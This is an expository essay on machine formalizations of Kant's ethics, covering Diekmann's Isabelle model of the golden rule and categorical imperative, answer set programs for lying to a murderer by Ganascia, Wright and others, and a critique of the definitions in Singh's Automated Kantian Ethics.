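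Write act(q, w, h) for the action that results when person q carries out intended action h in world w, and m(p, a) for "by maxim m, action a is good from p's standpoint". Diekmann's golden rule is then

Golden(w, m, h): ∀p ∀q m(p, act(q, w, h)).

Everyone takes a turn as the actor, and everyone judges every turn. Four people give sixteen judgments, which Isabelle can simply calculate.

### A theft judged from every position

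Let Alice own 5, Bob 10, Carol −3 and Eve 0. The intended action is to take 5 from whoever owns 10, and the maxim is individual progress.

| Who acts | Alice then owns | Bob | Carol | Eve | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 5 | −3 | 0 | Bob |
| Bob | 5 | 10 | −3 | 0 | Nobody (the attempt fails) |
| Carol | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Bob |
| Eve | 5 | 5 | −3 | 5 | Bob |

Three of the sixteen judgments are negative, so the theft fails the golden rule. Alice never objects, because the thief always steals from the person with 10 and she has only 5. If the test covered only whether Alice would accept the theft no matter who committed it, the theft would pass, but it fails because the test also covers Bob's judgments.

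This looks different from Gensler's "same situation" clause, which has Alice judge a case where she is in Bob's place. Diekmann's way of swapping people connects the two.

### Exchanging two people

A swap function exchanges everything the world records about two people. Swapping Alice and Bob leaves Alice with 10 and Bob with 5. An intended action h is well-formed in a world w if, for all p and q,

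h(p, w) = swap(p, q, h(q, swap(p, q, w))).

In other words, letting p act must have the same result as swapping p and q, letting q act, and swapping them back. The theft meets this condition. If Alice steals, she ends with 10 and Bob with 5. If they are swapped first, Alice starts with 10 and Bob with 5. Bob then takes 5 from her, which leaves her with 5 and him with 10, and swapping them back gives Alice 10 and Bob 5.

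Diekmann's example of an intended action that is not well-formed is "if I am Alice, change nothing; otherwise set everyone's possessions to 0". When Alice acts, the world stays the same. If Alice and Bob are swapped first and Bob acts, everyone ends with 0, and swapping them back doesn't restore the lost possessions. The swap moves possessions but not names, so a rule that treats Alice specially still refers to her after Bob has taken her position.

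Names can also enter by accident. One version of the theft picks the first person on the program's list who owns 10. Suppose Alice and Bob both own 10 and Alice is listed first. Alice would then steal from herself and change nothing, while Bob would steal from her and end with 15. The list order singles out Alice just as her name would. Diekmann removes this dependence on order by making the theft fail when there is more than one possible victim. Selecting people by what they own is still allowed, so "Dispossess everyone who owns more than I do" is well-formed.

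A maxim is well-formed if person p's verdict on an action always matches person q's verdict on the same action with p and q swapped. "I must not lose anything" meets this condition, but "Alice must not lose anything" does not. The second maxim permits Alice's theft from Bob but forbids the swapped version, in which Bob steals from her and what she has falls from 10 to 5.

*Theory SchleierNichtwissen*, the source file for these definitions, is named after John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. The idea of testing moral claims by rearranging individuals is older than Diekmann's program. In *Morality Without Purity*, a chapter of his book *Universalizability* (1979), Rabinowicz states universalizability as invariance under automorphisms, which are rearrangements of individuals that preserve the structure they belong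 to. He holds in the book that if a has a duty to help b, the duty doesn't arise from their being those particular individuals.

The file also proves a lemma that brings back role reversal. If the intended action is well-formed and the maxim behaves suitably under swaps, Bob's verdict on what Alice does in the actual world is the same as Alice's verdict on what Bob does in the swapped world. In the swapped world, Bob takes 5 from Alice, who objects. Asking Bob therefore amounts to asking Alice to judge from Bob's place. The lemma assumes that everyone applies the same maxim, so the model can represent a masochist's unusual preferences only if someone records them as part of the world.

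### Testing the maxim itself

The golden rule judges an intended action by a given maxim. Diekmann's categorical imperative judges the maxim. With WF for "well-formed" and Can for "is able to carry out", it says that for every intended action h,

WF(w, h) ∧ ∃p [Can(p, w, h) ∧ m(p, act(p, w, h))] → Golden(w, m, h).

If someone could do h and the maxim approves from that person's standpoint, then h must pass the golden rule under the same maxim.

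Each condition before the arrow excludes a type of case. Without WF, the rule that singles out Alice would count against sensible maxims, because she approves of changing nothing while the others, following the same rule, would wipe out Bob's possessions. Can excludes Bob's attempt to rob himself. The attempt changes nothing, so any maxim that permits inaction also permits the attempt, and without Can this would count as permitting theft. The last condition, m(p, act(p, w, h)), limits the test to actions the maxim permits.

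Individual progress fails the test on theft because Alice can steal, approves of her own gain, and harms Bob by stealing. Diekmann tested five intended actions under several maxims in the starting world above. An action is "allowed" if it passes the golden rule. If it fails, it is "forbidden" when nobody who could do it approves of doing it, and "undecided" when someone who could do it approves. In the undecided case, the maxim fails the categorical imperative.

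| Maxim | Create 5 for oneself | Steal 5 | Set everyone to 0 | Ruin everyone | An impossible act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I do not lose | Allowed | Undecided | Undecided | Forbidden | Allowed |
| I gain | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody loses | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The total does not fall | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
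| The total rises | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

"I do not lose" and "nobody loses" always give the same result under the golden rule, because everyone judges the action. They differ only in whether Alice approves of her own theft. The last three maxims all pass the categorical imperative on these five actions, but they give different verdicts on theft and on doing nothing. Theft leaves the total at 12, so "the total does not fall" allows it. Since this maxim and "nobody loses" both pass the test, the verdict on theft depends on which one the modeller wrote down.

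### Only trivial maxims pass in full

These passes hold for a list of five intended actions. Diekmann proves that a maxim that approves of everything and a maxim that approves of nothing both pass for every intended action, and he says he has no non-trivial example of such a maxim. One obstacle is an intended action he calls ambiguous, which ruins everyone if you own an even number and creates 5 for you if you own an odd number. It mentions no names and is well-formed. Alice, with 5, approves of what she would do, but Bob, with 10, would ruin everyone. The maxims "I do not lose", "nobody loses" and "the total does not fall" all fail for this action.

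The same construction makes every maxim fail the full test in this world unless it permits every change or none. Suppose that a maxim permits some change from Alice's standpoint, and let X be any other change, however harmful. Consider the intended action "if you own 5, make the first change; otherwise make X". All four people own different amounts, so one can describe both changes by amounts alone, and the intended action is well-formed. Alice, who owns 5, can carry it out, and the maxim permits the result from her standpoint. The categorical imperative then requires the maxim to permit X from everyone's standpoint when Bob does it. Since X could be anything, the maxim must permit everything. The same argument applies if the maxim permits a change from anyone else's standpoint. The result holds wherever no two people own the same amount.

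Diekmann resolves this by splitting the ambiguous action in two, so that one part fails for owners of even numbers and the other fails for owners of odd numbers. "Nobody loses" then allows the creative part and forbids the ruinous one. He also proves that "nobody loses" and "the total does not fall" pass for every well-formed intended action whose verdict for the person acting stays the same when any two people trade places. For these two maxims, the added premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. Well-formedness makes Alice's acting after a swap with Bob equivalent to Bob's acting in the original world, so the premise already means that everyone who can act gets the same verdict.

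### Combining maxims, and a link to utilitarianism

Any intended action that passes the golden rule also meets the categorical imperative's requirement for it. The converse is false, because a maxim that rejects everything meets the requirement, but no action passes the golden rule under it. If at least one person can carry out h, the requirement holds for h if and only if either everyone accepts h whoever does it, or each person who could do h rejects doing it.

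Under the golden rule, an action passes "m₁ and m₂" exactly when it passes both maxims. Passing either maxim is enough to pass "m₁ or m₂", but an action can also pass it while failing both, because m₁ may hold for some people and m₂ for the others. For example, every theft passes "I gain or I do not gain".

Combining maxims is less regular under the categorical imperative. If two maxims pass for an action, so do their "and" and their "or". But any maxim, even one that fails, passes when joined to "reject everything" with "and", because the result approves of nothing. With "or", one passing maxim is not enough. "Reject everything" passes, but "reject everything or I do not lose" is equivalent to "I do not lose", which fails on theft. Diekmann also states this, but his printed counterexample is vacuous because it falsely assumes that a maxim accepted only by Bob passes. Anything follows from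 a false assumption, so Isabelle rightly accepts the proof, but the example doesn't support his claim.

Diekmann links the golden rule to utilitarianism by turning a maxim into a measure of happiness. He counts an action as right if its total happiness is not negative, which is weaker than requiring the greatest possible total. Each person who accepts the action under the maxim contributes 1, and each who rejects it contributes minus infinity. He proves that, for a finite population, an intended action passes the golden rule in every world exactly when its outcome is right in every world, whoever acts. The infinite penalty ensures that a single rejection makes the action wrong. With a penalty of −1, Alice's theft would score 3 − 1 = 2 and count as right. The theorem therefore shows that one can rewrite the golden rule as a sum, but this sum rules out the trade-offs between people that utilitarians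 normally accept.

### Taxes

In the tax example, a world records each person's yearly income, and an action reduces it by the tax. Under the maxim, if someone earns at least as much as I do, I must not pay more tax than they do or have more left afterwards.

Suppose that Alice earns 8, Eve 5, Bob 3 and Carol nothing. "I pay 1" fails the golden rule because, if Bob is the one who pays, Alice pays nothing despite earning more. "Everyone pays 1" passes. Diekmann is pleased that a principle of equal treatment emerges without his having specified one. But the equality is limited, since the flat charge passes even though it leaves Carol at −1.

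Diekmann then tests a simplified version of the German income tax of 2022, which charges 0, 511 and 1,857 euros on incomes of 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000 euros. It passes both the golden rule and the categorical imperative for this one intended action. He also proves a general result about tax schedules that never charge more than a person earns and leave incomes up to 9,888 euros untaxed. Such a schedule satisfies the maxim in every world if and only if people with higher incomes never pay less tax and never end up with less money. This condition is almost the same as the maxim, so the proof mainly confirms that two descriptions of a fair schedule match. He wanted to require rising tax rates too, but couldn't because rounding to whole euros can lower the rate as income rises. A 25% tax, for example, takes 25 euros from an income of 100 and also from an income of 103, where the rate is only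 24.3%.

### The same outcome with a different purpose

Diekmann says that describing actions only by measurable results probably conflicts strongly with Kant. Jahn's *Kants »kategorischer Imperativ«* includes a passage where Kant makes moral worth depend on unseen inner principles rather than visible actions. Diekmann replies that he finds talk of intentions without their intended results too abstract. His choice also lets him use Isabelle's existing library of proofs without building a separate logic of morality, because Isabelle's logic already treats functions with the same outputs as equal.

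Anna might borrow 5 from Ben intending to repay him, or intending never to. In the number world, both intended actions add 5 to what the borrower owns and subtract 5 from what the lender owns. Because they give the same result for every actor in every world, they are one function in Isabelle's logic, and no maxim can accept one while rejecting the other. Following events until the debt falls due would not always distinguish them, because an honest Anna who loses her job also defaults.

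Diekmann runs into a similar problem with gifts. Possessions can be negative, so he can prove that stealing 5 from Bob is the same function as giving Bob −5. Under individual progress, ordinary gifts also fail, because the giver loses something. He therefore adds to the world a list of the agreements each person accepts. A transfer counts as consensual if everyone affected had accepted exactly that change and the agreement then disappears from their lists. If Alice gains 3 from Bob, she ends with 8 and he with 7 whether she stole it or he agreed, and only the lists distinguish the two cases. The maxim "nobody loses, or everyone affected agreed" allows the agreed transfer and forbids the theft.

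This extension still doesn't rule out Anna's false promise. Ben agrees to hand over the money because he believes her, so the false promise counts as consensual. The agreements list only how much each person gains or loses, not what Anna plans to do later. A modeller could add her plan to the world the way Diekmann added consent, but the model's verdicts would then no longer depend on measurable outcomes alone.

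## Maxims with exceptions: default reasoning and answer sets

Diekmann's golden rule rejects an action over a single objection, but most moral rules people live by allow exceptions. Someone who thinks lying is wrong may still lie to a man looking for his victim without giving up the rule. Logicians call such a rule a default because it applies unless something about the case defeats it.

### Three ways a machine might apply Kant's test

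In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Powers compares three ways for a machine to apply the Formula of Universal Law: bare consistency, commonsense reasoning with defaults, and coherence. The essay first appeared in 2006, and Powers had raised some of the same concerns a year earlier.

To test for bare consistency, the machine stores a maxim and some facts, generalizes the maxim to everyone, and looks for a contradiction. It then classifies the act in deontic logic as forbidden if its maxim fails, obligatory if the maxim of omitting it fails, and otherwise permissible. Powers worries that this test may be vacuous, since it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Anna's false promise passes, for example, because "Everyone in need lies" is consistent. The test does reject "I will lie to Ben and not lie to him", but that contradiction is obvious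 without a machine.

Powers considers strengthening the test with subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. In Anna's case, the two premises about belief in the earlier proof would serve as such rules. But the verdict then depends mostly on the added rules, which have no exceptions. Suppose that Ben believes everyone who asks him for a loan, and that Anna asks him. Her promise would get her the money even if everyone in need lied, so her maxim should pass on the practical reading. The machine still finds a contradiction and forbids the lie, because one background rule implies that Ben believes her and another implies that he doesn't.

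Commonsense reasoning removes that clash by storing the background rules as defaults, which apply unless something in the knowledge base defeats them. Lenders normally stop believing people in need if they all lie, but the machine withdraws this conclusion when it is given the facts about Ben. Two defaults can support opposite conclusions, so the machine needs some way to choose between them. Its verdicts are also provisional, since a new fact may reverse them.

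To test coherence, the machine stores the maxims it has accepted and checks whether a new one fits. Powers compares this to belief revision, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. If Anna already has the maxim of dealing honestly with lenders, the false promise doesn't fit. But she could restore consistency by dropping either maxim, and if a machine started with a swindler's maxims, honesty would be the one that didn't fit. The machine therefore needs a ranking of which maxims to give up first, and its moral verdicts then depend largely on that ranking.

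Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, observe that it is unclear how the machine would make such an update, and that Powers considered all three readings only abstractly. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) treats formalizing the first formula as an open problem. *Automated Kantian Ethics* later addressed it using dyadic deontic logic. Other researchers pursued the second reading, using software built for default reasoning.

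### How a new fact cancels a conclusion

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies. Adding that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins don't fly, creates a contradiction but doesn't remove that conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 replaces the first premise with a weaker rule, which concludes that a bird flies if it is consistent to suppose that it does.

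Answer set programming is a way to run such rules on a computer. A program is a list of rules of the form "head `:-` body", which means that the head holds if the body does. A rule without a body is a fact. A rule without a head is a constraint, which rules out any solution where its body holds. In a body, `not p` means that the program cannot derive p. `-p` means that p is false, and the program must derive it like any other conclusion.

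Here is a program in which lying is wrong by default:

```
lies(anna).
wrong(X)   :- lies(X), not excused(X).
excused(X) :- protects(X).
```

The last line excuses people whose lie protects someone from a killer. To find the program's solutions, called answer sets, we guess a set of conclusions and check whether the rules reproduce it. Suppose we guess that Anna lies and acts wrongly. The guess doesn't include `excused(anna)`, so `not excused(anna)` counts as satisfied and we can remove it from the second rule. The rules then yield the same two conclusions, so the guess is an answer set, and it is the program's only one.

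Suppose we add the fact `protects(anna)`. The guess that Anna lies, protects someone and acts wrongly no longer works, because the third rule also yields "excused", which the guess left out. The guess that she lies, protects someone and is excused works, because it contains "excused", so we delete the second rule for Anna, and the remaining rules yield exactly those three conclusions. Adding a fact to the program has therefore removed the verdict that she acts wrongly.

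The new program no longer derives that Anna's lie is wrong, but it doesn't derive that the lie is permissible either. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) calls this a weak exception, which blocks a default, as opposed to a strong exception, which establishes the opposite conclusion. Adding the rule `-wrong(X) :- excused(X)` would make the exception strong. A developer who treats every act without a "wrong" verdict as permitted has made a further moral decision, which matters most where the program has the least information. The default can also produce the opposite error. If the program's input omits the killer, the program derives that the lie is wrong, because it cannot distinguish an absent excuse from an unreported one.

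### Kant and Constant as programs

The case of the killer at the door comes from a dispute in the 1790s. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued that an unconditional duty of truthfulness would be absurd, since people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant replied in 1797 that declarations must always be truthful, even to a murderer. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote both positions as answer set programs, along with a third that he calls Aristotelian. In his version, someone is hiding a friend, and telling the truth to those who ask will lead to the friend's murder.

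The Aristotelian program compares the worst consequences of each action and picks the less unjust one. The programmer specifies that lying and murder are each worse than anything not listed as an exception, which makes each worse than the other. In half of the answer sets the agent tells the truth, and in the other half it lies. The program can choose between them only if the programmer adds a line ranking the lie above the murder. Ganascia notes that no general principle supports that line.

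For Kant, he removes the ranking of consequences. An action now needs a maxim behind it, and if "I" adopt the maxim of lying when questioned, so does everyone else. The program then applies a requirement that an ideal society must meet, given here with shortened names:

```
untrust(P)  :- maxim(P, lie).
trust(P)    :- not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- not trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

Ganascia says the requirement is that at least one person can be trusted, and reports that it forces "I" to tell the truth. But the third line of the printed rules makes a world ideal if somebody in it is not trusted, so universal lying passes and universal honesty fails. Replacing `not trust(P)` with `trust(P)` gives the result he describes.

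Even when corrected, the program is closer to Mill's reading of Kant than to the practical one. It rejects the maxim because a society without trust would be, in Ganascia's word, a nightmare. Nothing in the program makes the lie fail, and the killer's intended victim may be safe in the universalized world. The generalized maxim also leaves out the circumstances. Ganascia takes Kant to regard speech as a public act, so a lie in this program has a speaker but no listener. The program can therefore test "lie when questioned" but not "lie to a murderer."

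The program generalizes only the maxims of "I" to other people. Ganascia adds a rule that Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. The program accepts this rule, but nobody trusts Peter as a result. If Peter ran the program with himself as "I", the same policy would fail.

Constant's program gives each speech act a listener and makes truthfulness a default. One tells the truth unless the listener doesn't deserve it, and the listener doesn't deserve it if the worst consequence of the truth is worse than a lie. Every answer set contains the lie. Ganascia points out that nobody had to state in the program that lying is better than denouncing a friend. The program gets this result because it checks whether murder is worse than lying, but never whether lying is worse than murder. Both hold by the same kind of default, so the tie in the Aristotelian program is still there.

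### Two versions of Constant's exception

In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), including Ganascia, return to the dispute by encoding a stylized version of Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists ask the prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but he first names Madrid, which is false, and then the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be. The program represents Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts, so it classes both answers as lies even though the second is accurate.

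Their Kant has two maxims, never to enable a killing and never to assert what one does not believe. Pablo's lies violate the second, and the answer he believes true violates the first, so he has no permissible option if he must answer. Silence violates neither maxim, though the Falangists harm him for it. The programmers enter the two prohibitions directly, and no step in the program generalizes a maxim to everyone. They therefore model Kant's conclusion about lying but not the test that was supposed to support it.

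Constant's position comes in two versions. One permits a lie if the listener is a murderer and so has lost the right to the truth. The other permits it if honesty would have had worse results. Both excuse Pablo's lies. Icard and colleagues then replace the Falangists with a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive for killing Ramon. Deleting the facts that label the questioner a murderer is enough to make the first version forbid the lie, while the second still permits it. The maxim "lying is wrong, with exceptions" therefore cannot settle this case until it specifies whether the exceptions depend on who is asking or on what would happen.

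### Wright's objection: expose the conflict

In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Ava Thomas Wright objects to programs that settle conflicts of duty on their own authority. The argument concerns legal duties, which others may enforce. Wright reads Kant's claim that a collision of duties is inconceivable as a demand on legislators and courts, because it seems false as a description of law. For example, a town can put up a stop sign in front of a military base where another law forbids stopping. Nobody may rightfully enforce contradictory duties, so when two laws conflict, a legitimate authority has to qualify one of them.

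This rules out several popular repairs. Standard deontic logic does not allow such clashes, as Chisholm's puzzle showed. Weaker logics allow the clash and block the inferences that would otherwise follow from it, but they leave the citizen with both duties. Cautious default reasoning accepts only conclusions that hold in every answer set, so it leaves the disputed point undecided.

Suppose the law requires punishing killers and forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. If the rules are written as "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", neither gives a ruling, because both exceptions apply. Wright gives each rule an open-ended qualification instead. A rule applies unless it is qualified, and it counts as qualified whenever its conclusion is absent from the answer set. The program then has three answer sets. The first rule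 is qualified in one, the second rule in another, and both in the third. A constraint requiring a ruling removes the third. The remaining two are the court's options, and each records which rule was qualified.

After the court chooses, a programmer writes its choice into the losing rule. In a second example, a ban on murder conflicts with a permission to use force in self-defence, and the program again returns two answer sets. Adding "unless in self-defence" to the ban leaves only one answer set. The ban keeps its open-ended qualification, so a later defence, such as insanity, can create a new conflict.

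Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, argues that the answer sets of Ganascia's programs merely reflect moral choices Ganascia made while writing the code. Wright thinks the Constant program makes more sense, since it at least shows how an added principle changes the outcome. But Constant says only that one may lie to the murderer, whereas the program has no answer set in which one tells the truth.

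### One conflict, two programs

Suppose that Ben is hiding in Anna's house and that Carl, who means to kill him, asks where he is. Silence would give Ben away, so Anna can only tell the truth or deceive Carl. A program in Constant's spirit needs two rules:

```
tell  :- asked, not threat.
-tell :- threat.
```

Given a question and a threat, its single answer set has Anna deceive Carl. A program in Wright's style uses four:

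```
tell  :- asked, not q1.
q1    :- asked, not tell.
-tell :- threat, not q2.
q2    :- asked, not -tell.
```

The constraint that there must be a ruling leaves two answer sets. In one, Anna tells the truth and the duty to protect Ben is qualified (`q2`). In the other, she deceives Carl and the duty of truthfulness is qualified (`q1`). If there is no threat, she tells the truth in both programs.

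The first program is plainly more useful at the door, because Anna has to answer now and has no court to choose between two answer sets. Wright could reply that the proposal was never meant for private ethics, where nobody may enforce the duties and the demand for consistency doesn't apply in the same way. But a household robot in Anna's place would still have to act.

The case for telling the truth is stronger if Anna is asked where Ben is while testifying under oath, with Carl listening in the courtroom. Wright thinks Kant had something close to this case in mind, since a legal system cannot work if witnesses may lie for good causes. Suppose someone now adds a rule that witnesses must tell the truth. If it is added to the first program as `tell :- oath`, the program derives both `tell` and `-tell` and has no answer set. To fix this, the programmer must decide which rule takes priority,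 and the finished code will show that choice but not that the rules conflicted. In the second program, the new rule has its own qualification, and both options stay visible until a court has ruled.

Wright works through a fuller version with a duty to testify truthfully, a permission to lie to prevent harm, and a duty to lie to prevent harm. Each rule can be qualified or left unqualified, which gives eight combinations. Requiring consistency and a ruling leaves three, in which lying is forbidden, required or merely permitted. If a court decides that preventing harm never excuses perjury, only the combination that forbids lying remains. On Wright's reading, Kant would have written the duty to testify truthfully so that it could not be qualified.

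Once a court has ruled, Wright's program can give the same outputs as one in which the programmer wrote the exception on their own. The two programs differ in who chose the exception and in whether anyone can see that a choice was made. The method also exposes only conflicts between rules that someone has entered. If nobody enters the rule about oaths, the program treats Anna's testimony just like her answer at the door.

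Wright's *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* suggests that belief revision may work better than default logic here. This would be a legal version of Powers's third reading. Powers's machine had no way to determine which maxim to give up, but in Wright's scheme a court decides.

### Is it still a universal law?

An exception that belongs to the maxim does no harm to Kant's test. "Everyone tells the truth unless the listener means to kill" is a sentence about everyone, and one can imagine a world in which all follow it:

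∀x (Asked(x) ∧ ¬Threat(x) → Truthful(x)).

Testing a maxim with exceptions needs no default logic if the list of exceptions is complete. If the list ends in "or something else turns up", there is no definite law to imagine, so the test cannot start. Default rules also cannot determine which exceptions are morally relevant.

The test also works with defaults among the background facts. The default "lenders normally stop believing" makes the verdict on Anna's promise provisional, but the law being tested still covers every borrower in need. Her maxim fails until someone shows that lenders would keep believing such promises, as passengers keep believing airline schedules.

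The test stops working when the universal law itself includes the default. Suppose the software models a world where people in need lie unless they are exempt, and nearly everyone except Anna turns out to be exempt. Lenders meet few liars, so they believe Anna and give her the money. Her maxim passes, although Kant's formula is meant to reject plans that work only because others don't do the same.

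Ganascia's proposal for a more flexible categorical imperative has nearly the same problem. It would accept any system of maxims that always leaves at least one decision compatible with a harmonious society. His text describes a society where people can trust almost anyone, but the corrected rules require only one trustworthy person, so a society of 1,000 people with 999 liars would qualify. The proposal tests whether a society remains tolerable despite its exceptions, and a maxim can pass even if not everybody could follow it.

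Wright's method avoids this because a court's ruling turns an open-ended exception into a stated condition. "Unless in self-defence" applies to anyone who is attacked. But the program would also accept "unless the shooter is Anna", since that too leaves a single consistent answer set. Wright requires rulings to be justifiable as well as consistent, and the judges have to check justifiability themselves.

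## Whether a plan still works when everyone adopts it

On Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant, Anna's false promise is wrong because it would no longer bring in money if everyone in need made one. *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Lavanya Singh's 2022 bachelor's thesis at Harvard, turns this reading into an axiom for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Singh also wrote a paper with the same main title for that year's German Conference on Artificial Intelligence. She chose Kant's theory because it is the easiest to automate, and doesn't claim that it is the best. A program can examine the structure of a maxim without tracking all the consequences of an act.

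Her code adds about 100 lines to the Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic. She reports that it proves that lying is prohibited and that joking and lying to a murderer are permissible, each from a few everyday facts. But the definitions printed in the paper differ from her explanations of them. Read literally, they prohibit every maxim that the axiom covers, and the proofs succeed for reasons unrelated to lies or jokes. Changing the definitions can recover the argument against lying.

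### A maxim in three parts

Singh follows Onora O'Neill in including circumstances, an act and a goal in every maxim, and writes the maxim as (C, A, G). The circumstances and the goal are propositions, each either true or false in any given possible world. The act is a sentence with a gap for a person, such as "… falsely promises to repay". Putting Anna or Carl into the gap gives a proposition, so one maxim can apply to everybody.

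The definitions below are quoted from *Automated Kantian Ethics*. M is the maxim (C, A, G), s is the person acting, p is any person, and a w after a bracket means "at world w".

| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| will M s | ∀w (C → A(s)) w | At every world where the circumstances hold, s does the act. |
| effective M s | ∀w (will M s ↔ G) w | The goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim. |
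| not universalizable M s | ∀w (∀p will M p) → ¬effective M s | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for s. |
| well-formed M s | ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w | The circumstances contain neither the goal nor the act. |

Singh's version of the Formula of Universal Law is an axiom that applies to every maxim M and every person s. If M is well-formed for s at every world but is not universalizable for s, then M is prohibited for s at every world.

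Here, willing a maxim means behaving in line with it. If Anna makes false promises whenever she is short of money, she wills the maxim of doing so, whatever she has in mind. She also trivially counts as willing it at any world where she has plenty of money.

The definition of "effective" is strict because it requires the goal to fail whenever Anna doesn't will the maxim. If she could also earn the money by working, the false promise would not count as effective. But the definition doesn't require the promise to cause the payment, so her lie would count as effective if she happened to inherit money in exactly the worlds where she lies.

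Singh herself added the well-formedness condition. Her example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which can't guide anyone's action. While working in Isabelle, she found that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it also covers badly formed maxims. She regards this as a philosophical discovery made with the software's help, because the literature on Kant doesn't discuss the condition.

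The paper gives no definition of "prohibited". In a logic with the operator O{A|B}, the plainest choice is O{¬A(s)|C}, meaning that s ought not to do the act in those circumstances. On this reading, a badly formed maxim can produce a contradiction. If a maxim has impossible circumstances and an impossible goal, everyone wills it at every world because the circumstances never arise, but the goal always fails. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom would forbid its act in the impossible circumstances. But Carmo and Jones's logic allows no obligations in an impossible context.

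Singh also ran two checks with the model finder Nitpick. Before she added the axiom, Nitpick found a countermodel to it with one person and one world, so the axiom doesn't already follow from the base logic. After she added it, Nitpick found a model with two people and one world in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent. Blanchette and Nipkow's *Nitpick* describes the program as fundamentally a finite model finder, which is enough here because each result needs only one small model.

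### Lies, jokes and a murderer at the door

Some critics of Kant argue that his ban on lying also bans jokes in which the speaker says something false. Korsgaard replies that a lie works by deception, whereas a joke is meant to amuse and can do so without anyone believing it. Singh bases her first two proofs on this difference. Both start from these assumptions:

1. The maxim m consists of circumstances c, an act a and a goal g.
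2. m is well-formed for every person at every world.
3. m is a lie (in the other proof, a joke).
4. If everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh calls this the convention of trust.
5. The circumstances c hold at every world.

A maxim is a lie if its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires that someone believe it. A maxim is a joke if its act requires the same thing but its goal doesn't require belief. Singh calls both definitions thin, since the first leaves out the liar's intent and the second leaves out humour.

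The intended argument against lying is that if everyone tells the lie, nobody believes it, by assumption 4. The lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, so the goal fails and the maxim is not universalizable. This argument doesn't apply to a joke, which can achieve its goal even if nobody believes it.

Singh's third proof concerns Kant's example of the murderer. Suppose again that Carl means to kill Ben and asks Anna whether Ben is at home. If everyone lied to murderers, Carl would presumably expect a lie and search the house anyway, so Anna's lie seems to fail Kant's test. Korsgaard answers that Carl has to hide his purpose and suppose that Anna doesn't know who he is, so he has no reason to expect a lie. His deception keeps her lie effective even if everyone in her position tells it.

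The proof lists six assumptions:

1. The murderer's maxim is well-formed.
2. Anna's maxim is well-formed.
3. Ben is protected only if the murderer believes that he is not at home.
4. If one person believes that another is uttering a falsehood, the first doesn't believe what the other says.
5. If a maxim is universalized, and one person believes that another takes herself to be in its circumstances, then the first believes that the other does the act.
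6. The murderer is at the door at every world.

Singh considers assumption 5 the strongest assumption among the everyday facts. She defends it by arguing that people who see many others do something in certain circumstances will assume that everyone does it. But airline passengers go on believing false schedules, which is a reason to doubt this.

### Eight tests

Singh also compared three systems on eight tests: the base logic with nothing added, the base logic with Kroy's formula, and her own.

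| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does not already follow from the base logic | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An obligation on one person holds for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A duty to do both A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are prohibited | Fails | Fails | Passes |
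| The system represents whole maxims | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Acts that rely on a convention, such as false promising, can be prohibited | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Natural acts, such as killing, can be prohibited | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Passing the fourth test guarantees passing the third. If Anna had a duty to lie and a duty not to lie, she would have a single duty to both lie and not lie, and the logic rules out duties to do the impossible.

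Singh wrote the tests alongside the system and checked her formalization against them as she went, a practice called test-driven development. This is a sensible way to build software, but it means that her system's perfect score measures how well it meets her own specification, which Kroy's formula was never designed to meet. The sixth test also depends on what the input format contains, as one can see without a proof.

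A more serious gap is that no test on the list requires the system to allow a harmless maxim. Three of the tests require it to prohibit something, and a system that prohibited every maxim would pass all three.

### Why every well-formed maxim fails

The printed definitions describe such a system, at least for the maxims that the axiom covers. The problem starts with the definition of well-formedness, which requires both "if C, then G" and "if C, then s does A" to be false at every world. An if-then statement is false only where its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed for Anna only if its circumstances hold everywhere, its goal is achieved nowhere and she never does the act.

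Suppose that Anna's maxim meets this condition. Then:

1. She is short of money at every world, and makes a false promise at none.
2. At every world, "if Anna is short of money, she makes a false promise" is false, so she doesn't will the maxim.
3. Since Anna doesn't will it, it is false at every world that everyone wills it.
4. "If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for Anna" is true, because the "if" part is false.
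5. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

These steps don't depend on promises, so they also prohibit the maxim of asking for a loan and repaying it. The maxim also counts as effective by Singh's definition, because Anna never wills it and never gets the money, so willing and goal match.

The paper prints Nitpick's countermodel to the axiom, which follows this pattern. The model has one world and one person. The maxim's circumstances are true there, the person doesn't do the act, and the goal is false. Every countermodel must contain a maxim of this kind, because the axiom covers no others.

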